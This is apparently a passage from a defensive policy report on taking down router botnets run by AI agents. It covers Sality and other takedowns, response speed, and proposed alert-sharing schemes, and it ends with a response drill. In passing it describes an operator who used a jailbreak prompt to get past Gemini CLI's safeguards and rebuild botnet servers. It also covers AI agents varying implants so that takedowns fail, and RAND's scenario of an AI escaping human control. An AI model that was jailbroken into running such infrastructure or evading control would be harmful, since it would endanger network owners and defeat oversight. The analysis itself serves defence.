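Sality, the peer-to-peer botnet that had operated for 23 years, had no central server to seize. Its bots kept lists of "super peers", reachable machines that formed the backbone of the network. eSecurity Planet's *CrowdStrike Disrupts Sality Botnet After More Than 20 Years* explains that the bots didn't verify these peers' identities, so any reachable machine that completed the right exchange of messages could join. On 31 August, CrowdStrike began removing the real super peers from the lists and inserting its own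 sinkholes. SecurityWeek reports that, at the same time, police in the United States, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania took down the web addresses where bots would have fetched new malware.

CrowdStrike says that all infected machines now contact its sinkholes, but the infections remain until the owners remove them. CircleID's *International Operation Disrupts Sality Botnet After More Than Two Decades* explains that the figure of 11 million devices in some reports is the number of internet addresses linked to Sality over its lifetime, so the number of machines may have been far lower.

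| Case | Size | Main partners | Preparation | Method | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker, 2009 | Millions of computers | Microsoft, ICANN, registries in over 100 countries | Weeks | Blocked domains | At least five million infected computers; author unknown |
| GameOver Zeus, 2014 | About 300,000 computers | FBI, police in over ten countries, security companies | Almost two years | Replaced peer lists, took over proxies and backup domains | About 30,000 infections a year later; leader free |
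| Volt Typhoon's routers, 2023 | Hundreds of US routers | FBI, private companies | Unclear | Deleted malware remotely | Vulnerable routers; operators free |
| Four botnets, March 2026 | Over three million devices | US, Canada, Germany, technology companies | Unclear | Seized servers and domains | Devices that still needed repair |
| NetNut, July 2026 | Over two million devices | FBI, Google, Lumen, Shadowserver | Unclear | Seized domains, disabled accounts and apps | Main sales website, at first |
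| Sality, August 2026 | Over 15,000 computers | US, Bulgaria, Hungary, Romania, CrowdStrike, Shadowserver | Up to nine years | Replaced peer lists, removed malware downloads | Infected computers that contact sinkholes |

The difficulty of a takedown depends more on how the devices receive orders than on how many there are. To take over a peer-to-peer network, somebody has to understand its protocol well enough to use it against the operator. Sality, a peer-to-peer network, was the second-smallest in the table, yet CrowdStrike called it the company's most complex takeover.

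### Changing a router without asking its owner

Remote removal changes the device itself, whereas a sinkhole only redirects its messages. The device's owner hasn't agreed to the change and usually can't be told beforehand, because a warning might reach the network's operator. To the owner, the removal may look much like another break-in. The judge who approves it normally hears only the government's side.

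In the Volt Typhoon case, the Justice Department defended the operation as narrow. The government had tested it extensively on the relevant Cisco and NetGear routers. It did not affect the routers' normal functions or collect the content of anyone's communications, and owners could undo the changes by restarting their routers. The FBI also notified the owners, through their internet providers if it had no contact details. In the Qakbot case, the FBI removed only what the botnet's operators had installed and left other malware alone.

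These limits address the concern about surveillance fairly well, although the assurances come from the agency that ran the operation. The routers' owners still hadn't consented, since notice came afterwards. The limits also weaken the repair, because a change that disappears at the next restart protects the router for less time than new firmware would, though it is less intrusive.

The risk of damage is harder to dismiss. If removal failed as often as the firmware installation in the earlier example, 250 of the 50,000 routers would stop working, and one of them might be in a clinic. Intrusion is also more difficult to justify against a latent network, which may never cause harm, than against a botnet that is already locking hospitals' files. Before removing a latent network, the government should therefore have good evidence that the routers are under common control and a tested way to restore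 any that fail.

Taking down a network is also harder when it crosses national borders. The Volt Typhoon operation covered only routers in the United States. If American agents secretly altered routers in another country, that country could reasonably treat it as hacking, and other governments could cite the precedent to justify entering American devices.

Leaving cleanup entirely to owners has a poor record. Millions of computers still had Conficker after a year. Internet providers are a better first option. Many lend routers to their customers and can already update them remotely, so they may be able to remove an implant under the existing contract. Court-approved removal makes more sense for routers that no provider manages and whose owners don't respond.

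Sinkholing often makes removal less urgent, because it cuts the operator off without touching the device. It doesn't work on an implant that never contacts anyone and waits for a special packet. A provider that knows the packet's pattern may be able to block it, but otherwise somebody has to alter the router itself, so the objection about consent is hardest to avoid with these implants.

### Methods that need a shared weakness

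Most of these takedowns succeeded because defenders could use something the devices had in common. AI agents might give every router a different implant, which would weaken some takedown methods more than others.

| Method | What the devices must share | If every implant were different |
|---|---|---|
| Seize servers or redirect domains | A server, or a formula for finding one | Works if the routers still share servers |
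| Replace peer lists | A protocol that accepts unknown peers | Works only among routers with the same protocol |
| Send an uninstall order through the botnet | A command format that defenders can imitate | Mostly fails |
| Delete implants remotely | An implant design and a way to reach it | Fails as a mass operation |
| Issue a security update | A flaw and a manufacturer that still issues updates | Works for one router model at a time |
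| Arrest the operator or suspend accounts | Nothing | Works, but leaves the footholds |
| Reset, update or replace each router | Nothing | Works unless the firmware or the update is itself compromised |

Differences between implants hinder server seizures less than any other technical method, since 50,000 different implants that report to one server still lose contact when police seize it. But if the operator used 1,000 servers, as in the earlier example, defenders who seized 900 would leave 5,000 routers under the operator's control.

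Peer-to-peer networks limit how much agents can vary the implants, because routers that exchange orders need a common protocol. Agents could still divide the 50,000 routers into 50 networks of 1,000, each with its own protocol. Defenders would then need 50 investigations like the one that took years for Sality. If the agents also made each router verify its peers cryptographically, the trick that worked against Sality would fail.

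Variety among implants would hinder remote deletion most, because somebody has to test the deletion on each combination of implant and router. If a team needs two weeks per combination, one implant for each of 50 router models would require 100 weeks. A different implant for each of 50,000 routers would require 100,000 weeks, or about 1,900 years.

Europol and nine countries dismantled three malware networks in November (Otto, 2026, *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*). Dismantling a network doesn't change the passwords it has already stolen, so account owners or the companies that run the accounts still have to replace them.

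Resetting or replacing each router is the method that depends least on the implant, but it also takes the most work. At $60 each, the price used earlier, replacing all 50,000 compromised routers would cost $3 million. If defenders couldn't tell which routers were compromised, replacing all 20 million would cost $1.2 billion.

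## Whether responders could keep pace

An intruder with AI tools can spread through a company's servers in minutes, while taking down a botnet has often needed months of preparation. But defenders don't have to match the intruder's speed at every step. They can spend weeks mapping a latent network as long as its operator doesn't notice them. They need to be fast when agents are breaking into something important and when the operator starts to react.

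### Minutes for intruders, days for defenders

Microsoft published unusually precise timings for one intrusion on 1 December 2026. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026), an intruder got into a web application at an unnamed internet provider and was querying subscriber records about seven minutes after the first command investigators recovered. The intruder placed backdoors on three more servers within 13 minutes. When direct outbound connections failed, the intruder built a relay through another machine within minutes.

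The compromised servers contacted an address that also hosted a console for CyberStrikeAI, an AI tool for penetration testing. Microsoft could not tell which steps the AI performed and which its operator did. The seven-minute count also starts at the first recovered command, so it leaves out any earlier preparation. ThreatRoundup's *AI-Assisted Intruders Hit an ISP’s Subscriber Data in Seven Minutes* (2026) reports that Microsoft observed the same habits in seven other intrusions, at victims including a national rail operator and two universities.

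A breach at an internet provider is a particular problem because much of the search for a latent network depends on providers. The records in this case included customers' locations and equipment identifiers, which could help agents choose routers to attack without scanning for them. An intruder who stayed inside a provider might also read its security team's messages and learn of an investigation.

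Other attacks have been both fast and large. In a case Google described in September, a criminal group's agents compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours (The Hacker News, *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours*, 2026). John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, expects criminals to prefer "attacks that are faster than we can respond to". Trent (2026), in *ARTEX at Scale*, summarises CrowdStrike's account of a China-linked operator who directed agents against more than 200 organisations in 11 days, or about 18 a day.

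| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| Intruder places backdoors on three more servers at an internet provider | 13 minutes |
| Agents compromise thousands of credentials | Under 6 hours |
| Attackers exploit a flaw in Ivanti Sentry after someone publishes a demonstration | Within 24 hours |
| US federal agencies must patch the most dangerous flaws | 3 days |
| Victims or outsiders discover an intrusion (Mandiant's median for 2025) | 14 days, or 122 for espionage |
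| GreyNoise publishes its findings on the ASUS routers after the first alert | 72 days |
| The FBI and its partners prepare the GameOver Zeus takedown | Almost 2 years |

Comparing 13 minutes with two years exaggerates the defenders' disadvantage, because the first figure is for a few servers at one company and the second is for a botnet of about 300,000 computers. Building a large network also takes time. At the rate assumed earlier, 1,000 routers a day, agents would need 50 days to collect 50,000, and a provider that checked its records every week would have seven chances to notice.

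Defenders are most clearly behind in patching. CISA introduced the three-day deadline on 10 June 2026, partly because AI had shortened the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation. The Ivanti flaw was the deadline's first real test, according to Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026). An agency that used its full three days would have been exposed for at least two. Botnet operators can be even faster. *The Industrialization of Botnets*, by Verma, Patel and Dulude, reports that operators now exploit flaws within hours of disclosure. CISA's deadline doesn't apply to households, and many old routers will never receive an update.

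### Seizing a server that takes six minutes to replace

The agent that ran the dental clinic's botnet had a new command server running in six minutes, and its operator lost little by giving up the old one. Help Net Security's *Russian cybercriminal used jailbroken Gemini CLI to rebuild botnet infrastructure* (2026) reports that the operator kept the whole operation in three text files, about five kilobytes in total: a prompt for getting around the model's safeguards, a description of the botnet and a migration guide. Anyone with a copy could restart the operation on another computer. TrendAI's *侵害までわずか6分*, the Japanese version of the company's report on the case, concludes that takedowns still work but will have less effect if attackers can rebuild faster than defenders respond.

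When an AI agent can quickly replace a seized server, the effect of the seizure depends on whether the compromised devices can find the new one. Suppose 50,000 routers check in once a day at a domain name, and police seize the server but not the domain. Six minutes later, the operator's agent points the domain at a new server. Only about 200 routers would have tried to check in during the gap, and they could try again the next day. If police also take over the domain and the implants have no other channel, the operator loses all 50,000 routers, no matter how many new servers the agent sets up.

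Withdrawing an attack tool seems to achieve less than seizing a domain name. The developer of ARTEX, the AI tool used in the campaign against 200 organisations, withdrew its source code on 8 October. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers found 8,427 ARTEX control consoles on the public internet between June and late November, 7,596 of which first appeared after the withdrawal. News of the attacks probably attracted many of the new users, and some consoles belong to researchers and honest testers. But copies were already circulating, so the withdrawal could not stop the spread. The intruder at the internet provider replaced CyberStrikeAI with a modified version of ARTEX on the same infrastructure.

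The median ARTEX console stayed reachable for eight days, so a court order that takes two weeks might come too late for most of them. But that median is probably too low, because about half of the consoles were still online in the last week of the count and their full lifetimes are unknown. Blocking individual addresses is even less durable, since some ARTEX agents replaced blocked addresses within minutes.

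The compromised routers are harder to replace, since the operator would need 50 days of break-ins at the rate above. A domain name or cryptographic key built into the implants is also hard to replace, because the operator has to reach every router to change it. Once a manufacturer fixes a previously unknown flaw, agents have to find another way into the updated routers. Defenders with limited time should therefore give priority to the names, keys and routers. Servers are still worth seizing, mainly for evidence, since one may contain a list of the compromised routers or the instructions given to the agents.

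### Who would respond today

No single organisation could deal with the 50,000 routers. Internet providers can block traffic to a command server within hours, and can often update the routers they lend to customers. For other routers, the manufacturer has to write an update and test it on each affected model. Cloud and AI companies can suspend an account at once, if they can tell which customer is responsible. Police can seize servers and arrest people, usually with a court's approval. National cyber agencies, such as CISA and Britain's NCSC, mostly issue warnings and coordinate the response.

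These organisations regularly work together. In June 2026, Microsoft helped take down and block the domains behind two malware families, StealC and Amadey. In November, the US Justice Department removed the Gootloader malware from more than 100 servers (Phillips, 2026, *Justice Department strips malware blamed for US cyberattacks, seizes web domains*). Investigators had linked Gootloader to ransomware attacks on at least 44 American victims. A latent network has no such victims yet, so prosecutors would probably give it lower priority.

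Staffing is a constraint, at least in the United States, where CISA lost about a third of its workforce during 2025. But total headcount is a crude measure, because the drill at the end of this section would need a few people who can reverse-engineer router firmware at short notice. Governments rarely publish how many such people they have.

Reporting duties are strictest in the EU. Under its NIS2 directive, internet providers and other important organisations must send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. From 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act also requires manufacturers to report within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their products. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, proposed the same 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines as NIS2. The US Congress ordered a 72-hour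 reporting rule for critical infrastructure in 2022, but CISA had not put it into force by the start of 2026.

These reporting rules don't suit a latent network well. The EU directive covers incidents that could cause severe disruption as well as those that already have, but a provider will report a few hundred routers behaving oddly only if someone there recognises them as such an incident. A household that owns a compromised router has no duty to report it and usually hasn't noticed anything wrong.

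Governments also rehearse their responses to cyberattacks. CISA runs an exercise called Cyber Storm about every two years, the EU's cyber agency runs Cyber Europe, and British teams take part in Locked Shields, organised by a NATO-accredited centre in Estonia. In June 2024 CISA also brought government and industry together for a first tabletop exercise on AI security incidents. Exercises usually involve an attack that has already started, so they are good practice for the last hours of a takedown but less useful for the harder decision of whether to act against a network that has done nothing yet.

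### The proposed alert standard and exchange

In their May 2026 report, Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose two ways to get information to these responders sooner. The simpler one is an Agent Security Alert Standard, a common format for public warnings about attacks by AI agents. They say AI companies' current warnings come late, rarely include details such as server addresses, and often name a product but not the model version. In its account of the 2025 campaign against about 30 organisations, Anthropic did not explain how it had measured the AI's 80% to 90% share of the work.

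Under the standard, an alert would name the exact model, the software that directed the agents and the methods used to get around the model's safeguards. It would also state how much of the attack was automated, using agreed definitions. Both people and machines could read the alert. An industry group, perhaps the Agentic AI Foundation or the Frontier Model Forum, would write the first version of the standard, and an established standards body could take over later.

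Agents can quickly change addresses and file hashes, so the standard would give priority to their methods and tools. This makes more sense for a fast intrusion than for a latent network. To search a month of old flow records, 40 internet providers need the command server's address, even if the operator has since changed it. Publishing the address would also warn the operator, so providers should get it privately first. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recognise that agents may read public alerts and adapt.

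Their other proposal, an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange, would combine data that no single company could interpret alone. An AI company might notice an account studying the login page of one router model, while a cloud company notices a rented server receiving brief daily connections from thousands of homes. Either observation could be innocent, but together they would justify an investigation. Members would send data from sensors that monitor customers' requests, or from a shared network of decoys, to a common centre in near real time.

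AI and cloud companies would run the exchange, preferably with money from one or more governments. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite two precedents. Google launched the Global Signal Exchange in 2024 to fight fraud. It has grown from 40 million to more than 700 million shared signals, about 60% of which were new to the organisations that received them. In the American energy sector, a programme called CRISP automatically collects network data from utilities that serve about 70% of the North American electricity market.

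The precedents show that companies will share data on this scale, but both had easier conditions. The new exchange might need customers' conversations with AI models, which are much more private than the addresses of scam websites. Utilities in CRISP protect themselves by sharing, whereas an AI company would mostly be protecting other people's routers. Other obstacles include competition and privacy law, the risk of exposing trade secrets, and doubts about the future of the 2015 US law on sharing such information. Attackers who broke into the exchange could also learn what defenders can detect.

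For the 50,000 routers, the exchange's larger weakness is its membership. The proposed core members are AI and cloud companies, but internet providers have the flow records and manufacturers have the firmware, so the exchange would need close links with both. It would also receive little information about an operator who runs an open-weight model on private hardware, at least until the routers contacted a member's server.

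As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that either the standard or the exchange had started. The proposal's next step is only for governments to commission plans for the exchange and study whether its sensors are feasible.

### AI for sorting alerts and repairing flaws

Defenders can also use AI to work faster. Sophos, a security company whose analysts investigate thousands of incidents a year, reports that AI models cut investigations of known attack patterns from hours to minutes. It adds that these models don't replace the systems that pick a single threat out of billions of events. Sophos sells such services, so it has an interest in both statements, but AI agents also helped Hugging Face analyse its break-in in hours instead of days.

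Suppose an analyst needs 30 minutes per alert and an AI system needs two. One analyst would need more than 10,000 hours to review the earlier list of 20,450 alerts, of which only 450 were true. Thirty copies of the AI could finish it in a day. But the delay would then come from the technicians, who would still need about 1,200 hours to open the 605 routers that remained after a second check.

AI can also write repairs quickly. In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43 of them. They took 45 minutes on average and cost about $152 per task. Models have improved a great deal since. However, these systems had the software's source code, and for many routers only the manufacturer has the source code.

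Owners also have to install a repair once it is written, which millions failed to do in Conficker's case. Installing updates faster is risky too. In the July 2024 accident that grounded flights, CrowdStrike had sent a faulty update to customers around the world at once, without first trying it on a small group. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, although CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes.

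A provider can limit the damage from failed updates by updating a few routers first. If it starts with 5,000 of its 500,000 routers and 0.5% of the installations fail, 25 households lose their connection instead of 2,500. Waiting a day to see the results does little harm while the compromised network is idle, but much more once an attack has begun.

Some defensive agents can act on alerts, for instance by disconnecting a machine, and a mistake could shut down a hospital system. OODA Loop's *Agentic SOC Alliance Wants To Set Rules For AI Cyber Defense* describes a group with 15 founding members, including CrowdStrike, that wants to define and test what such agents should be trusted to do. Until those tests exist, it would be sensible to let an agent save records or block one known address by itself, but to require a person's approval for any change to a customer's router.

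### RAND's last resorts

Every response so far relies on defenders being able to isolate the compromised machines. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), from the American research organisation RAND, considers a case where they can't. The paper assumes that an AI has escaped human control and spread around the world, and examines three drastic ways to stop it.

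One option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics below. Covering the world would take many detonations, which would cripple power grids and hospitals and might start a nuclear war. Even then, some shielded equipment could survive with the AI still on it.

Shutting down the internet worldwide would do less physical damage, but the internet has no central switch. Thousands of independently run networks would have to disconnect, and the AI could keep running on any machine that still had power. The shutdown would also cut defenders off from one another.

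The remaining option is to release specialised AI programs that hunt the rogue AI or take over the computing power it needs. These programs would have to spread to other people's computers, much as the rogue AI did. Nobody has shown that they would defeat the rogue AI or that people could control them afterwards. RAND concluded that existing technical tools might not provide an effective response.

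None of these options would make sense against 50,000 compromised routers. Shutting down the internet would not remove the hidden network, because the implants would still be there when service returned. Disconnecting only the compromised routers would be far less harmful, but defenders would have to identify them first.

### A drill from Monday to Friday

Suppose that on Monday morning one of the 40 internet providers finds 200 routers of the same model in a month of flow records, all contacting an unfamiliar server. If the provider samples one packet in 1,000 and the routers check in daily, as in the earlier example, the records show only about a quarter of the compromised routers. The provider therefore has nearly 800 of them, and if the other 39 providers have similar numbers, the whole network has about 31,000. The delays in the table are estimates for a well-organised provider.

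| Day | Decision | Who decides | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Save flow records that would soon expire | Provider's security team | Minutes, if it needs no approval |
| Monday | Test whether a new router of this model contacts the same server | Provider, with help from the manufacturer | A few hours to a day |
| Tuesday | Collect and examine some of the 200 routers | Provider and the customers concerned | One or two days, because customers need replacements |
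| Tuesday | Inform the national cyber agency and other providers | Provider's managers and lawyers | Half a day to two days |
| Wednesday | Search the other 39 providers' records for the server | Each provider | Hours to more than a week |
| Wednesday | Preserve the server's data and identify the customer | Police and the hosting company | Hours with a cooperative company, weeks if a foreign court has to approve |
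| Thursday | Ask AI companies whether an account has worked on this router model | Cyber agency and AI companies | Days, since there is no standard request |
| Thursday | Start work on a security update | Manufacturer | Weeks, or never for an old model |
| Friday | Block the server, keep watching or prepare a takedown | Agency, police and providers | At least a day, as none can overrule all the others |

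By Friday evening, the defenders would be doing well if they had a confirmed implant and results from half of the providers. They would probably not have an update or a foreign court order.

The first provider could block the server on Monday afternoon without asking anyone. That would protect its nearly 800 customers from orders sent through that server, but it might alert the operator, who would still control about 30,000 routers elsewhere. Unless the routers are already attacking something, the provider should probably wait, privately warn any hospitals among its affected customers, and prepare a joint cut-off.

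The providers should agree by Wednesday on what would trigger the cut-off early. If many of the routers suddenly download a new program or switch to another server, every participating provider should block both servers at once, without another meeting. This requires someone with the authority to do it to be on duty at all times. A team that works 40 hours a week is away for 76% of the week, and an agent that can build a new command server in six minutes can do so while the team is away.
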